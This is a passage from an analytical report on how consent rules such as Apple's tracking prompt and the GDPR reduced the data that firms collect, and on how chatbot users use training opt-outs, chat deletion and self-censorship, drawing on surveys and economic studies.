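or 700,000 records in this example. These belong to people who would say no to a question but won't go looking for a way to say no. As with the MIT students, the numbers alone can't show whether these people need more protection or just don't mind very much.

The 250,000 figure also assumes that the company asks everyone. If it instead left sharing off by default and waited for people to turn it on in the settings, it would probably get far fewer records, because even people who don't mind sharing have little reason to look for the setting.

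The 250,000 would also be unrepresentative of the whole million. In the survey by Baviskar and colleagues, men were more likely to accept than women, Americans more likely than Britons, and people under 25 much more likely than people over 55. A company that relies on consent therefore gets less data and a younger, more male sample, which matters if it wants to learn about people in general.

### What sellers lost

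Small online shops relied heavily on the data that ATT cut off. A shop that sells only climbing shoes can't afford to advertise to everybody, but Meta could find likely customers for it by seeing who bought similar things elsewhere. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2025) estimates what such sellers lost.

The researchers first studied the ads, using records from about 2,200 advertisers. Some Meta campaigns aim for purchases on the seller's own site, which Meta can connect to an ad only with outside data. Others aim for clicks, which Meta observes directly. They compared the two kinds of campaign within the same advertiser, before and after ATT. Some of the apparent fall in purchases occurred only because Meta could no longer see them, so the researchers compared click-through rates, the share of showings that lead to a click. The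 rate for purchase campaigns fell by 0.52 percentage points relative to click campaigns, a 37% reduction from a starting level of 1.4%.

An earlier experiment on Meta's own platform supports this result. Wernerfelt and colleagues, whose work Aridor and colleagues describe, ran some campaigns without outside data and found that the median cost of winning an additional customer rose by 37%. (The match between the two percentages is a coincidence, since they measure different things.)

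Aridor and colleagues estimated the effect on sales using data on 1,801 online retailers. They split the retailers at the median by the share of revenue that came from Facebook or Instagram visitors in the year before ATT, and followed both halves for 18 months afterward. In a 2024 draft, revenue in the more dependent half fell by 39% relative to the other half. In the published version, estimates from several methods range from 8% to 40%.

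The lower part of that range is easier to believe. Visitors from Meta's sites accounted for only 4% of the average retailer's revenue, and so for roughly 8% in the more dependent half. Losing all of those sales would reduce that half's revenue by about 8%, not 39%. The data understates Meta's role because it credits each sale to the last site the customer came from, so someone who sees a jacket on Instagram and searches for it on Google the next day counts as a Google customer. But Meta's true share would have to be several times the recorded one to explain a 39% drop. The year before ATT was also the first year of the pandemic, when online shopping boomed, and small shops that had grown through social media may have lost more sales than others when physical stores reopened. The two halves had similar revenue trends before ATT, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

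Small firms bore nearly all of the loss. The draft's estimates imply that revenue fell by about two thirds among smaller dependent retailers, relative to less dependent firms of similar size, while larger ones had no detectable loss. Since the calculation weights all firms equally, total online sales must have fallen by much less than 39%. In a separate group of 222 sellers, orders from new customers fell by 28.5% among those that spent most heavily on Meta, relative to the others. Orders from returning customers did not clearly change, which is consistent with the problem being finding new buyers.

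Sellers moved some of their advertising to Google. Among the more Meta-dependent advertisers, Google's share of spending rose by 4.8 points and TikTok's did not rise. Google had an advantage because it could still observe people across its own services, including search, YouTube, Gmail and Maps, as UCLA Anderson Review notes. A rule against combining data from different companies hurts a company less if it already collects data through many services of its own.

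### What Meta and the apps lost

To replace some of the missing data, Meta began reporting "modeled" purchases, which are statistical estimates of how many people who had refused tracking bought something after seeing an ad. It still had data on everything people did on Facebook and Instagram.

In February 2022 Meta told investors that Apple's change would cost it about $10 billion that year. According to its annual reports, its advertising revenue fell from $114.9 billion in 2021 to $113.6 billion in 2022, then rose to $131.9 billion in 2023 and $160.6 billion in 2024. These totals do not isolate the effect of ATT. Revenue might have fallen in 2022 anyway, because the advertising market was weak and TikTok was taking users' time. Later growth might have been faster without ATT. But the loss of data did not stop Meta's advertising business from growing.

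Meta could recover while some of the sellers who advertise with it did not, because sellers pay Meta to show ads and bear most of the risk that nobody buys. If an ad becomes a third less effective, Meta loses revenue only to the extent that sellers spend or bid less. Most of their budgets stayed with Meta. Aridor and colleagues infer from the sellers' lasting revenue losses that other advertising was a weak substitute, and that Meta therefore had considerable market power over them.

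Apps that sell advertising space lost money too. Kraft and colleagues found that in February 2022 American advertisers paid 51% more for an impression they could track. Applying that premium to the fall in the trackable share from 74% to 17% gives the change in the average price:

(0.17 × 1.51 + 0.83) / (0.74 × 1.51 + 0.26) − 1 ≈ −21%

The result depends almost entirely on the premium. Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti found a difference of only about 4% for tracking cookies on websites, and with that figure the same formula gives a loss of about 2%. The formula also assumes that the premium was the same before ATT, when trackable impressions were much more common and may have had a smaller premium.

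Kesler's study of 580,000 apps, revised in July 2026 and summarized by PPC Land (2026), found almost no shift over four years toward charging users to make up for lost advertising, though many people had expected one. ATT raised the likelihood that an app charged an upfront price by 0.07 percentage points, and the apps' data collection went up.

### Would people refuse a service they had chosen?

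Users lose almost nothing by refusing Apple's prompt, since Facebook still opens and shows their friends' photographs. The prompt is also about activity on other companies' apps and websites, so someone might refuse it and still be happy for Facebook to use what they do on Facebook. On this view, how people respond to ATT is weak evidence of how they treat a service they have chosen, such as an AI assistant.

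The survey by Baviskar and colleagues gives some evidence against this. Only about 27% of iPhone owners said they would accept personalized ads based on Apple's own data about them, even when the request appeared to come from Apple and used the friendly wording Apple uses for itself. The share was similar for most other companies. Few people seem to want personalized advertising, whichever company's data it uses.

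The objection is stronger when people must share data to get something they want. On Alipay, even very concerned users accepted about 70% of requests from mini-programs, because refusing meant going without the service, such as a bike or a meal. The comparison with Apple is rough, since its users differ from Alipay's in many ways, but it suggests that people decide mainly by what they get in return, and less by whether they already have a relationship with the company. If so, more people should agree to an assistant's memory, which improves the answers they get, than to training on the same chats, which does almost nothing for them.

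Meta may soon provide a better test. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability*, the European Commission said in December 2025 that Meta would offer EU users a version of Facebook and Instagram with less personalized ads, the first such choice on its networks. People already use these services and would keep them whichever version they picked.

### Who writes the question

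The advertising industry, which designed AdChoices, earned about twice as much from an ad when the viewer had not opted out. Apple had much less to lose from a prompt that discouraged tracking. It often takes a commission when people pay for apps but generally gets no share of the apps' advertising revenue, and its own ads do not use the identifier. Apple says that ATT gives users more protection than the law requires, which can be true even if the prompt also hurt its competitors. Apple could also enforce its choice in a way few regulators can, because apps had no other way to get the identifier.

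Competition authorities have since objected to the difference between the two prompts and to the burden on apps that must ask for consent twice. France fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, and Italy fined it €98.6 million that December. According to the University of Hamburg's *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs*, the French authority used the findings of Aridor and colleagues to reject Apple's argument that ATT had not harmed advertisers.

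In August 2026, Germany's Federal Cartel Office made binding Apple's commitments to change the prompt that apps use to ask for users' data. Apple will remove the word "tracking" and a warning symbol of a raised hand, and bring the wording and button order closer to those of its own prompt. Apps will have up to 4,000 characters, instead of a sentence or two, to explain why they want the data. The office's president, Andreas Mundt, said that raising consent rates was "expressly not our aim". *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design* (Reuter, 2026), a commentary on a German digital-rights site, calls the decision absurd and argues that it harms users by weakening a good warning. German newspaper publishers, who sell advertising, were among those who had pushed for the case.

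Apple said the changes would apply in almost all EU countries, according to a Reuters report carried by WDEZ. Rijo (2026), in *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one*, reported that the new prompt comes with iOS 27.2 and replaces the standard one in five of those countries. Apps there may also ask again a year after a refusal. If consent rises, it will take some care to separate the effect of the new wording from the effect of asking twice.

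An AI company that wants to train on its users' chats doesn't have to show them a prompt like Apple's. Within the limits of the law, it chooses the default, writes the question and decides where to put the setting.

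## What do chatbot users do about their own data?

Most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default, according to *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026). A user who objects has to change a setting, withhold information or stop using the chatbot. Nearly all the evidence on these choices comes from asking people what they have done, though a few researchers have watched people use a chatbot in a laboratory. Logs of real chats would be better evidence, but the most cautious users tend to be missing from them.

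### What users say they want

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and the group rated them more sensitive than emails or social media posts. But 47% said they discussed health with ChatGPT, 35.3% personal finances and 12.7% legal questions.

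The researchers call this a stark disconnect between concern and behavior, which overstates the finding. A conversation about an illness is sensitive because of its topic, and people routinely have such conversations with doctors. Someone who rates a chat as sensitive may only mean that they would hate for it to leak.

In an experiment within the same survey, each participant judged 30 short scenarios in which someone else received their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied the recipient, the purpose and the safeguards. People found the sharing more appropriate if they had consented, if the chats were anonymous or if personal details had been removed. Their judgments showed no detectable difference between hospitals and big technology companies as recipients, or between training AI models and personalizing advertising as purposes. But every scenario involved passing chats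 to another organization, and people may feel differently about OpenAI using chats they have already given it.

Participants also said whether they would let a chatbot use their search history, email or device. On average they were unwilling, whether offered better personalized answers or a subscription worth $200 a month. The average response was below the midpoint of the scale. Tran and colleagues describe this as respondents "uniformly" rejecting the offers, but some participants may well have been willing, and an assistant can read the email of people who agree without needing anyone else's.

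In June 2025, shortly after Meta started training AI on Europeans' data, the Gallup Institute asked 1,000 Facebook and Instagram users in Germany directly about the training. The Austrian privacy group noyb, which argues that Meta's AI training breaks the GDPR, commissioned the survey. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training, according to noyb (2025). Another 66% did not, according to MLex's *Meta's AI training opposed by two-thirds of German users, Noyb survey says* (2025), which leaves 27% who took neither side. The survey did not measure how many of the 66% had used their right to object.

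British chatbot users seem much less bothered. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues asked 211 people who used a chatbot at least monthly how much various uses of chat data concerned them. About 74% were not at all or only slightly concerned about a company training its models on users' chats, and 9% chose one of the two highest levels of concern. More people chose those levels for a leak of chat histories (63%) and for advertisers buying insights from someone's chats about an illness to sell that person remedies (52%).

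The German and British results are compatible. Someone can prefer that Meta not use their posts without worrying much about it, and few people would say they *want* a company to use their data when they get nothing obvious in return. Most likely, many people dislike AI training, but not strongly. They worry more about things that could affect them personally, such as a targeted advertisement or a leak of their data.

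### What users know

Some people who dislike companies training on their chats do nothing because they don't know that it happens or that they can refuse. In June and July 2024, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. Only 35.8% knew that companies could train models on what they typed, and 14.1% knew that they could opt out.

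Later figures are higher. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, published in 2025, 75.8% had heard of companies training on chats and 28.9% knew about the opt-out. Nearly three quarters of the German Meta users had heard of Meta's plans. Awareness has probably risen since 2024, but these figures don't measure the increase. Malki and colleagues described the practice and asked people if they had heard of it, which makes it easy to say yes. Their sample was also much smaller.

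People who know about the controls often misunderstand them. Malki and colleagues showed participants a mock settings page and asked what would happen if they opted out of training. Just over half (54%) correctly said the company would stop using their data in future but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would lose what it had learned from them, and 10% thought the company would keep training on their chats anyway. Almost half expected the model to forget their data within days if they deleted their chats. A person with these beliefs may put off opting out, assuming they can undo everything later.

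People are also confused about how chatbot memory works. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Kimi. Some believed that a chatbot remembered them because the company had added their conversations to its training data. Others thought memory lasted only for one conversation, and many said they did not know how it worked. Someone who confuses memory with training might switch off memory to stop the training. They would get less useful answers, and the company could still train on their chats.

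### How many people use the controls

The best available figures on opting out come from two surveys. One is the British survey by Malki and colleagues. The other is from *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026). It asked 354 Americans who used chatbots at least monthly for emotional or social support which controls they had used in those conversations.

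| What people said they had done | British chatbot users | Americans seeking support |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted chats | 31% | 46% |
| Opted out of training | 7% | 14% |
| Removed sensitive details from prompts | 27% | Not asked |
| Used a chatbot without logging in | Not asked | 35% |
| Deleted an account and its data | Not asked | 25% |

The opt-out figures come from very few people. The 7% who opted out were 15 people, about a quarter of those who knew the option existed. In the American survey, each participant answered questions about only four of nine controls, so the 14% who opted out there were roughly 22 people. The American rate may be higher because the conversations were more intimate. Some people may also have reported an opt-out they never made, since many misunderstand the settings.

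Deleting chats is several times as common as opting out, but much of it has little to do with AI companies. Many of the Americans who deleted chats wanted to hide them from a partner or relative who might pick up their phone. Others did not want to come across a record of a low point, and one called it a "cringe archive". Chat deletion is therefore a poor measure of how many people object to training.

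There is even less evidence on temporary chats, which most companies promote as the private way to use an assistant. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a small study of students, three participants mentioned using temporary chats before the study began, two mentioned deleting their history, and two mentioned opting out of training.

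Self-reports depend on memory and honesty, so it helps to observe what people do. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) gave ten computer science students an imitation of ChatGPT and ordinary tasks, such as summarizing emails and finding a clause in a lease. The documents contained names, addresses and social security numbers. The researchers did not mention privacy and recorded everything the students did.

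In the initial session, no student changed the training or memory setting, although both were in the usual place behind the profile icon. Eight students showed no sign of thinking about privacy and pasted in most of the sensitive information. One left out parts of some emails but stopped doing so in later tasks, and one hardly used the chatbot.

A few days later the students did similar tasks with a panel that appeared whenever they tried to send something sensitive. The panel had an option to disguise the details and shortcuts to the training and memory settings. Four students opted out of training and two switched off memory. A fifth student said they would opt out of training but left it on after reading the setting's description, which matched ChatGPT's.

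Ten students are too few to establish a rate, and the documents belonged to imaginary people, so the students had less reason to protect them than to protect their own. They also learned from the panel what to worry about. But the jump from zero to four is consistent with the effect of Apple's tracking prompt.

Seven of the students gave reasons for keeping memory on, mostly that it saved typing or improved the answers. This fits the idea that people share data more readily when they get something in return. However, the test exaggerated the downside of switching memory off, because doing so made the imitation chatbot forget everything except the latest message, even within one conversation. Users of the real ChatGPT lose much less when they switch it off.

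### Why an opt-out can make people uneasy

Kwesi and colleagues asked each participant to imagine a new chatbot with a particular privacy control, and to say how the control would change their willingness to use the chatbot and how protected they would feel. Of the nine controls, the option to delete conversations did best. The training opt-out came last for perceived protection and second to last for willingness.

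The differences were large. If a user has a 50% chance of giving a high rating for willingness when the chatbot lets them delete conversations, the study's estimates imply about a 24% chance of a rating that high when it offers a training opt-out instead. For perceived protection, the chance would fall from 50% to 20%.

These estimates compare the opt-out with deletion, so they do not show that a chatbot with an opt-out is less attractive than one with no controls. But the participants' written explanations show that the opt-out worried some people. They learned from it that the company might train on their conversations by default, which many had not considered. Several did not understand what training meant, and one was unsure whether it affected "only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". Others feared that their words would turn up in a stranger's conversation whatever they chose. Among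 those who understood the control well, 24 people resented that a company would profit from their distress without paying them.

Many participants also doubted that companies would keep their promises. 34% wrote that they were unsure whether privacy controls really worked, and 17% wrote that no control could protect them. The researchers did not ask everyone about this, so the true shares could be higher. Such doubts are hard to dispel because a user who opts out of training has no way to check that the opt-out worked.

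A company may therefore have a commercial reason to make deletion prominent and say little about training. That would also tend to keep the opt-out rate low, even if the company never meant to hide the opt-out setting.

Privacy controls can also increase the amount of data a company gets. A third of the participants said that these controls, especially deletion, would let them be more honest with a chatbot. One student in the laboratory study opted out of training, switched off memory and then stopped disguising names and addresses, because the company had promised not to train on them. If many people behave like this, a company that offers an opt-out loses training data but gets more candid conversations, which are useful for personalizing answers.

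### What people leave out of their chats

Opt-out rates don't capture how many people protect their privacy by leaving sensitive information out of their prompts. About half of the weekly users surveyed by Grosse and Ebert said they did this, compared with 27% in the survey by Malki and colleagues. That 27% is almost four times the share in the same survey who had opted out of training. People can edit a prompt without knowing about the settings or trusting the company.

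People are selective about what they hold back. When Malki and colleagues asked participants to assume that the information was relevant to their task, 93% were still not at all willing to share banking details, compared with 66% for contact details, 48% for work content and 21% for health and medical history. Most participants were thus at least somewhat open to sharing health information, which is consistent with the many Americans who discuss their health with ChatGPT. Some of the Chinese users whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed made details vague instead of leaving them out, and others avoided using the chatbot's memory.

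The laboratory results suggest that people overstate how careful they are. Without the panel, none of the ten students disguised any information, and only one deliberately withheld some. Real chat logs also contain plenty of personal data. Tran and colleagues describe analyses of large public collections in which users had typed health conditions, email addresses and even passport numbers. One such collection, ShareGPT, is no longer public, partly because it contained social security numbers. DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) reports a survey in which a third of chatbot users said they tell chatbots things they keep from other people, though DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and benefits from such a finding.

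Logs cannot show how common self-censorship is, because they do not record the names people decided not to type. They also come from unusually open people. Users of WildChat, one of the public collections, agreed to share their conversations for research, which people who worry about privacy would be less likely to do.

If a user leaves out a diagnosis or a salary, the omission makes almost no difference to training a general model, but the assistant will give that user worse advice, and the missing detail won't be in its memory to correct the mistake next time. Self-censorship could therefore limit personalization even if hardly anyone opts out of training.

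### Growth, and the missing opt-out rate

People have kept adopting chatbots despite this concern. Tran and colleagues cite a figure of over 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in early 2025, and the number had reached 700 million when OpenAI published *How people are using ChatGPT* later that year. Kwesi and colleagues put it at over 800 million in 2026. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* reports that growth then spread to more age groups and countries in the first quarter of 2026.

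This growth shows that privacy concerns don't outweigh the appeal of a useful product for most people who try it. It doesn't show that users accept training, because someone can use ChatGPT every day with training switched off. It also doesn't show how much faster use would have grown without privacy concerns. Surveys of chatbot users can't measure that either, because they leave out people who avoid chatbots.

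The most informative number would be the share of real accounts that have opted out of training. OpenAI must be able to count them, because it filters them out of its research. The company publishes detailed statistics on what people do with ChatGPT, and the latest, in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), run to September 2026. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, which describes an earlier release that ran to December 2025, states that the sample excludes deleted conversations and users who opted out of training, but does not state how many users that removed.

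If people who discuss their health or their marriage are more likely to opt out or to delete the conversation afterward, this exclusion causes OpenAI's figures to understate how often people use ChatGPT to discuss these subjects.

The survey figures of 7% and 14% are weak evidence about users as a whole, because both come from online panels in rich English-speaking countries and the 14% figure comes from people with unusually private conversations. Applied to 800 million weekly users, they would mean 56 million or 112 million people. Even at the higher figure, OpenAI could still train on the chats of 86% of users, before allowing for those it excludes for other reasons.

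The share of conversations lost could be larger than the share of users. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, in *From Awareness to Practice*, surveyed 267 American chatbot users, recruited through social media and personal contacts, and found that frequent users were more likely to say they would manage their privacy settings. That is only an intention, but suppose 7% of users opt out and each sends four times as many messages as other users. The company then loses

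(0.07 × 4) / (0.07 × 4 + 0.93) ≈ 23%

of all messages, including many from the people who use the product most seriously.

Two thirds of people told Gallup they did not want Meta to train on their data. Without the real opt-out rate, it is impossible to say whether 1% or 20% of such people act on that preference. Nor can anyone outside a company tell whether opt-outs jump after a leak and then fade, or build up year after year. That would take monthly rates, with separate figures for training and memory, and preferably the share of messages the opt-outs cover.

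## How much less data did firms collect and use after the GDPR?

Few companies publish how much data they lose when people refuse to share it, so economists have estimated the GDPR's effect from the business records of a cloud provider, an advertising firm in the travel industry and a web-analytics service. All three sets of records show a fall in European data after May 2018. The size of the fall depends on what the researchers counted and what they compared it with.

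### Why the effect is hard to measure

The GDPR took effect on the same day in some 30 countries, so researchers can't compare European countries that adopted it early with others that adopted it late. They usually compare Europe with North America instead. If something else hurt Europe's economy after May 2018, the harm would look like an effect of the GDPR in this comparison.

The comparison also understates the effect if the GDPR changed websites outside Europe, and there is evidence that it did. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, found that within six months of the GDPR, websites were using fewer outside technology providers, including sites outside the EU that served non-EU audiences and so had no duty to comply.

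Johnson also points out that compliance varied by industry, firm size and country, and over time. A small effect may therefore mean that the law requires little, or that many firms ignored it.

Refused cookies can also make a website's traffic appear to fall. Websites recognize returning visitors with cookies, small files stored in the visitor's browser. When someone refuses cookies, the site's statistics may stop counting that person. If this happens with 100 of a shop's 1,000 visitors, the shop records 900, the same number it would record if those 100 people had stopped coming.

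### Storage and computation in the cloud

The broadest evidence comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024; revised February 2026). The paper uses monthly records from 2015 to 2021 from one of the largest providers of cloud storage and computing. It compares about 16,300 European firms with about 16,400 American firms in the same industries that had used the cloud to a similar extent before the GDPR. It excludes firms with data on both continents, because the GDPR might apply to only part of their data.

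Before May 2018, storage followed the same trend among European firms and the comparison group. European firms then stored 12.9% less than would be expected from the comparison group in the first year, and 25.7% less in the second. They also used 7.8% less computation in the first year and 15.4% less in the second. The researchers treated differences in logarithms as percentages. Converted exactly, the second-year reductions are about 23% for storage and 14% for computation. The delay is not surprising, since only 10% of firms in one survey expected to comply before the deadline.

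The fall is measured relative to American firms, so European firms may not have deleted any data. If American firms doubled their storage from 100 to 200 units while European firms increased theirs from 100 to 155, the European firms would show a fall of about 23% despite storing 55% more than before.

The results were similar for firms that used only this provider and for start-ups, which rarely have their own machines. This suggests that the drop in data did not come mainly from firms moving it to a rival provider or to their own machines, where the researchers could not see it. Firms' computation also fell, though it should have stayed about the same if they had only deleted files they never used.

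Manufacturers cut their data storage most, by 40%, compared with 25% for software firms and 18% for other service firms. Demirer and colleagues suggest that data matters less to manufacturers, or that they had less sophisticated systems and found it simplest to keep less. The records don't show what the files contained, so some of the reduction may have been in data that wasn't about people.

### How firms combine data and computation

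Storing a quarter less data could be ruinous or trivial, depending on how much a firm needs the data and what it can use instead. Demirer and colleagues model this with a production function, a formula that relates a firm's inputs to its output. In their model, firms combine computation (C) and data (D) to produce what they call information (I):

I = (ωC^ρ + αD^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ω measures how productive the firm's computation is, and α is the weight of data. The exponent ρ determines how easily the firm can replace one input with the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If data becomes 10% more expensive relative to computation, a firm with σ = 0.4 raises its ratio of computation to data by about 4%. A firm with σ = 0 would not change the ratio, because it needs the two inputs in fixed proportions.

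The researchers estimated σ from how firms reacted to price changes at different data centers before the GDPR. It was 0.32 in manufacturing, 0.41 in services and 0.44 in software. At values this low, data and computation are strong complements, so more of one does little to make up for less of the other. For example, a shop that forecasts demand from past sales can't replace missing sales records by running its forecasting program for longer. This would explain why firms also cut computation, although the GDPR is mainly about data. If the two were close substitutes, European firms would have used more computation.

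The model also yields an estimate of how much the GDPR raised the cost of data. Demirer and colleagues treat the law as a hidden surcharge, λ, on the price of storage. It stands for costs that grow with the amount of data, such as keeping it secure, answering people's requests for access and risking a fine after a leak. A firm that minimizes its costs then chooses its inputs so that

log(C/D) = constant + σ log(p_D/p_C) + σ log(1 + λ) + σ log ω

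where p_D and p_C are the prices of data and computation. The researchers know the prices, and estimate ω from each firm's behavior before the GDPR and from American trends afterward. They attribute what is left to λ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that σ is 0.4 and the ratio of computation to data rises by 8% more than prices and trends explain. Then 1 + λ = 1.08^(1/0.4) ≈ 1.21, a surcharge of 21%.

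The estimated cost averaged 22.4%, and was about 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest. Nobody observed these costs directly, and the estimate includes costs that firms feared as well as those they paid. It also assumes that, without the GDPR, computation would have become more productive at the same rate in Europe as in America.

### Why a 22% increase becomes less than 1%

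On average, firms spent 23% of their information budget on data and the rest on computation. A 22.4% surcharge on data should therefore raise the cost of information by about 5.2% (0.23 × 22.4%). Calculating the increase separately for each firm gives an average of 4.2%, presumably because firms with larger surcharges tended to spend a smaller share of their budget on data. Firms saved 0.3 points by shifting slightly toward computation, which leaves an increase of 3.9%.

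Information is in turn a small part of what it costs to make a product or provide a service.

| | Software | Services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the cost of data | 28.1% | 20.3% | 15.3% |
| Rise in the cost of information | 5.32% | 3.28% | 2.47% |
| Information as a share of production costs | 11.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Rise in production costs | 0.62% | 0.16% | 0.08% |

Multiplying the second row by the third gives almost exactly the fourth. A software firm with variable costs of €100 million spends about €11.8 million of it on information. A 5.32% increase in that amount adds €0.63 million, or 0.63% of variable costs. The published figure is 0.62% because, in the model, the firm can use a little more labor and equipment in place of information.

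This last step is the roughest. The information shares come from industry surveys, and other plausible shares would give an increase for software firms of between 0.29% and 1.57%. The calculation also omits fixed costs, such as a data-protection officer's salary, and the value of anything firms decided not to build. Even so, the increase totals €18.1 billion a year across the three industries. It would be larger than average for firms that depend heavily on data. If information made up half of a firm's costs, the same 5.32% would raise its total costs by about 2.7%.

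### Fewer travelers to track, but easier ones

*The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) examines whether people refused to be tracked, which cloud records can't show. It uses data from a firm that places advertisements on travel-booking sites. When someone searches for a flight, the firm predicts whether that person will buy from the site they are on. If a purchase looks unlikely, it shows them offers from competing sites. The firm recognizes people by their cookies, so it can't track anyone who refuses them.

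The researchers compared five large European countries with the United States, Canada and Russia from April to July 2018. After the deadline, the firm saw 12.5% fewer cookies and 10.7% fewer searches in Europe, relative to the other countries. These averages include sites that ignored the new rules. European cookies dropped clearly on one multinational site that asked for consent, but not on another that didn't ask. If, say, half of the cookies came from sites that asked, the loss on those sites would have been about 25%.

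The people who remained were easier to track. Before the GDPR, the firm saw about 6% of European cookies again four weeks later. After the GDPR, that share rose by half a percentage point, or about 8% of its earlier level.

Aridor and colleagues think this happened mainly because people changed how they protected their privacy. Before May 2018, someone who blocked or deleted cookies stayed in the firm's data but got a new identifier each time, so they looked like a series of different people who each searched once and never came back. Once the same person could simply refuse consent, all of these apparent visitors disappeared from the data. On a large site that had introduced proper consent, the share of cookies with only one search fell sharply.

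This also means the 12.5% probably overstates the share of people who refused. A person whose browser blocked cookies and who made five searches counted as five cookies, so one refusal could remove all five.

Advertisers' average bids for a click rose by about 12%, and better measurement is a likely reason. Suppose five people click on an airline's advertisement and three of them buy a ticket. One buyer uses a cookie blocker, so the airline can't connect that purchase to the click. It counts two sales from five clicks, or 40%, when the true rate is 60%. If that buyer refuses cookies instead, they never see the advertisement, and the airline counts two sales from four clicks, or 50%. The advertisement seems to work better, so the airline bids more, even though the other four people are no more likely to buy a ticket than before.

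Bids rose gradually, as one would expect if advertisers were slowly learning that more of their clicks led to sales. A shortage of people to advertise to could also have raised bids, but they should then have jumped immediately, because the shortage began at once and advertisers set their budgets daily. Some people may also have consented only on sites they used often, which would make the remaining visitors easier to recognize. But this doesn't explain the higher bids well, because loyal customers of one site are poor targets for its competitors.

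The higher bids made up for some of the lost business. Clicks fell by 13.5%, and the firm's revenue probably fell too, though the revenue estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The firm lost the chance to target people who refused, since they never saw its advertisements. Its predictions of who else would buy did not get significantly worse, even though it was training its algorithm on data from fewer people.

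### Lost records or lost visitors?

In *Regulating Privacy Online*, Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024) used Adobe's web-analytics records for 1,084 online firms to try to separate visitors who had stopped coming from those whom websites had stopped counting. Recorded page views and revenue from EU users both fell by about 12% after the GDPR's deadline.

That estimate compares each site's results in 2018 with its own results in 2017. In their appendix, Goldberg and colleagues tried other comparisons.

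| Compared with | Recorded page views | Recorded revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The same sites in 2017 | −11.7% | −13.3% |
| The same sites' North American users | −8.1% | −5.6% |
| Both of these together | −5.4% | −13.9% |
| A weighted mix of 2017 sites, chosen to match the trend before the deadline | −8.7% | −1.4% |

Page views fell by 5% to 12% in every comparison. The fall in revenue is much less certain. With the last method, 22% of placebo tests, where there was no real effect to find, gave a result of similar size.

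To divide the fall into its two parts, the researchers start from a formula in their early presentation, *The online impact of privacy regulation* (2019):

recorded outcome = real outcome × share recorded

One equation can't determine both the share of users who refused consent and the real change in revenue, so the researchers needed more evidence. Page views and revenue per recorded visit rose after the deadline. These averages would have stayed the same if the people who refused had been a random sample of visitors, so those who consented must have been more valuable to the sites on average. The researchers built a model around that difference. In *Balancing act*, a 2023 policy brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, Goldberg reports that between 0.6% and 11.7% of users did not consent and that real revenue fell by at least 0.4%.

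This range is wide enough to allow almost any division between the two causes. As a rough check, suppose that recorded revenue falls by 12% and that the people who refuse are average customers. If 11.7% refuse, real revenue changes by

0.88 / 0.883 − 1 ≈ −0.3%

and if 0.6% refuse, by

0.88 / 0.994 − 1 ≈ −11.5%

Nearly all of the decline is a gain in privacy in the first case and lost business in the second.

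The appendix implies that recorded page views fell by about 26% for people who reached the sites through display advertisements and 22% for those who came from social media, compared with 7% for search engines. Goldberg takes the falls in traffic from display advertisements and email as a sign that the GDPR made marketing harder. The evidence from email is weak, since that traffic fell by only 10%, barely more than the 9% for people who went straight to the site. The fall in traffic from display advertisements is stronger evidence, but people who arrive at an unfamiliar site through an advertisement may also be more likely to refuse its cookies.

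### Banners that offered little choice

Low refusal rates partly reflect how websites asked, or whether they asked at all. The Register (2018) reported on a study of 6,759 leading websites across the EU, which found that 62.1% displayed a cookie notice in June 2018. Some notices only told people that the site used cookies, or made them confirm that they had seen the message, neither of which counts as consent under the GDPR.

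Sites that offered a choice often tracked people before they had made it. According to SIEPR, firms more commonly assumed that users consented until they said otherwise, which turned the law's opt-in rule into an opt-out rule in practice. In December 2019, the Dutch privacy regulator reported that many websites were asking for consent to tracking cookies in the wrong way.

Apple's prompt helped cut the share of American ad impressions that could be tracked from 74% to 17%. The GDPR's consent rule is at least as strict on paper, but the travel firm lost only an eighth of its cookies. The two figures measure different things, and people may object more to being followed between apps than to a travel site's cookies. Still, the size of the gap suggests that many Europeans were never clearly asked for consent and would have refused if they had been.

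Some publishers may also have broken the rules without knowing it. According to an HEC Paris article about research on trackers, advertisers can put cookies in a site's ads without telling the publisher, and only large, technically skilled publishers are likely to notice.

### Did the early fall last?

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg also counted the outside vendors that 27,000 websites contacted when a user arrived. The number fell sharply right after the GDPR took effect but had recovered by the end of 2018. Most of the vendors involved worked in advertising or other data-intensive businesses. The researchers found that the rebound did not come mainly from websites adding tools to manage consent, which would have been a harmless explanation.

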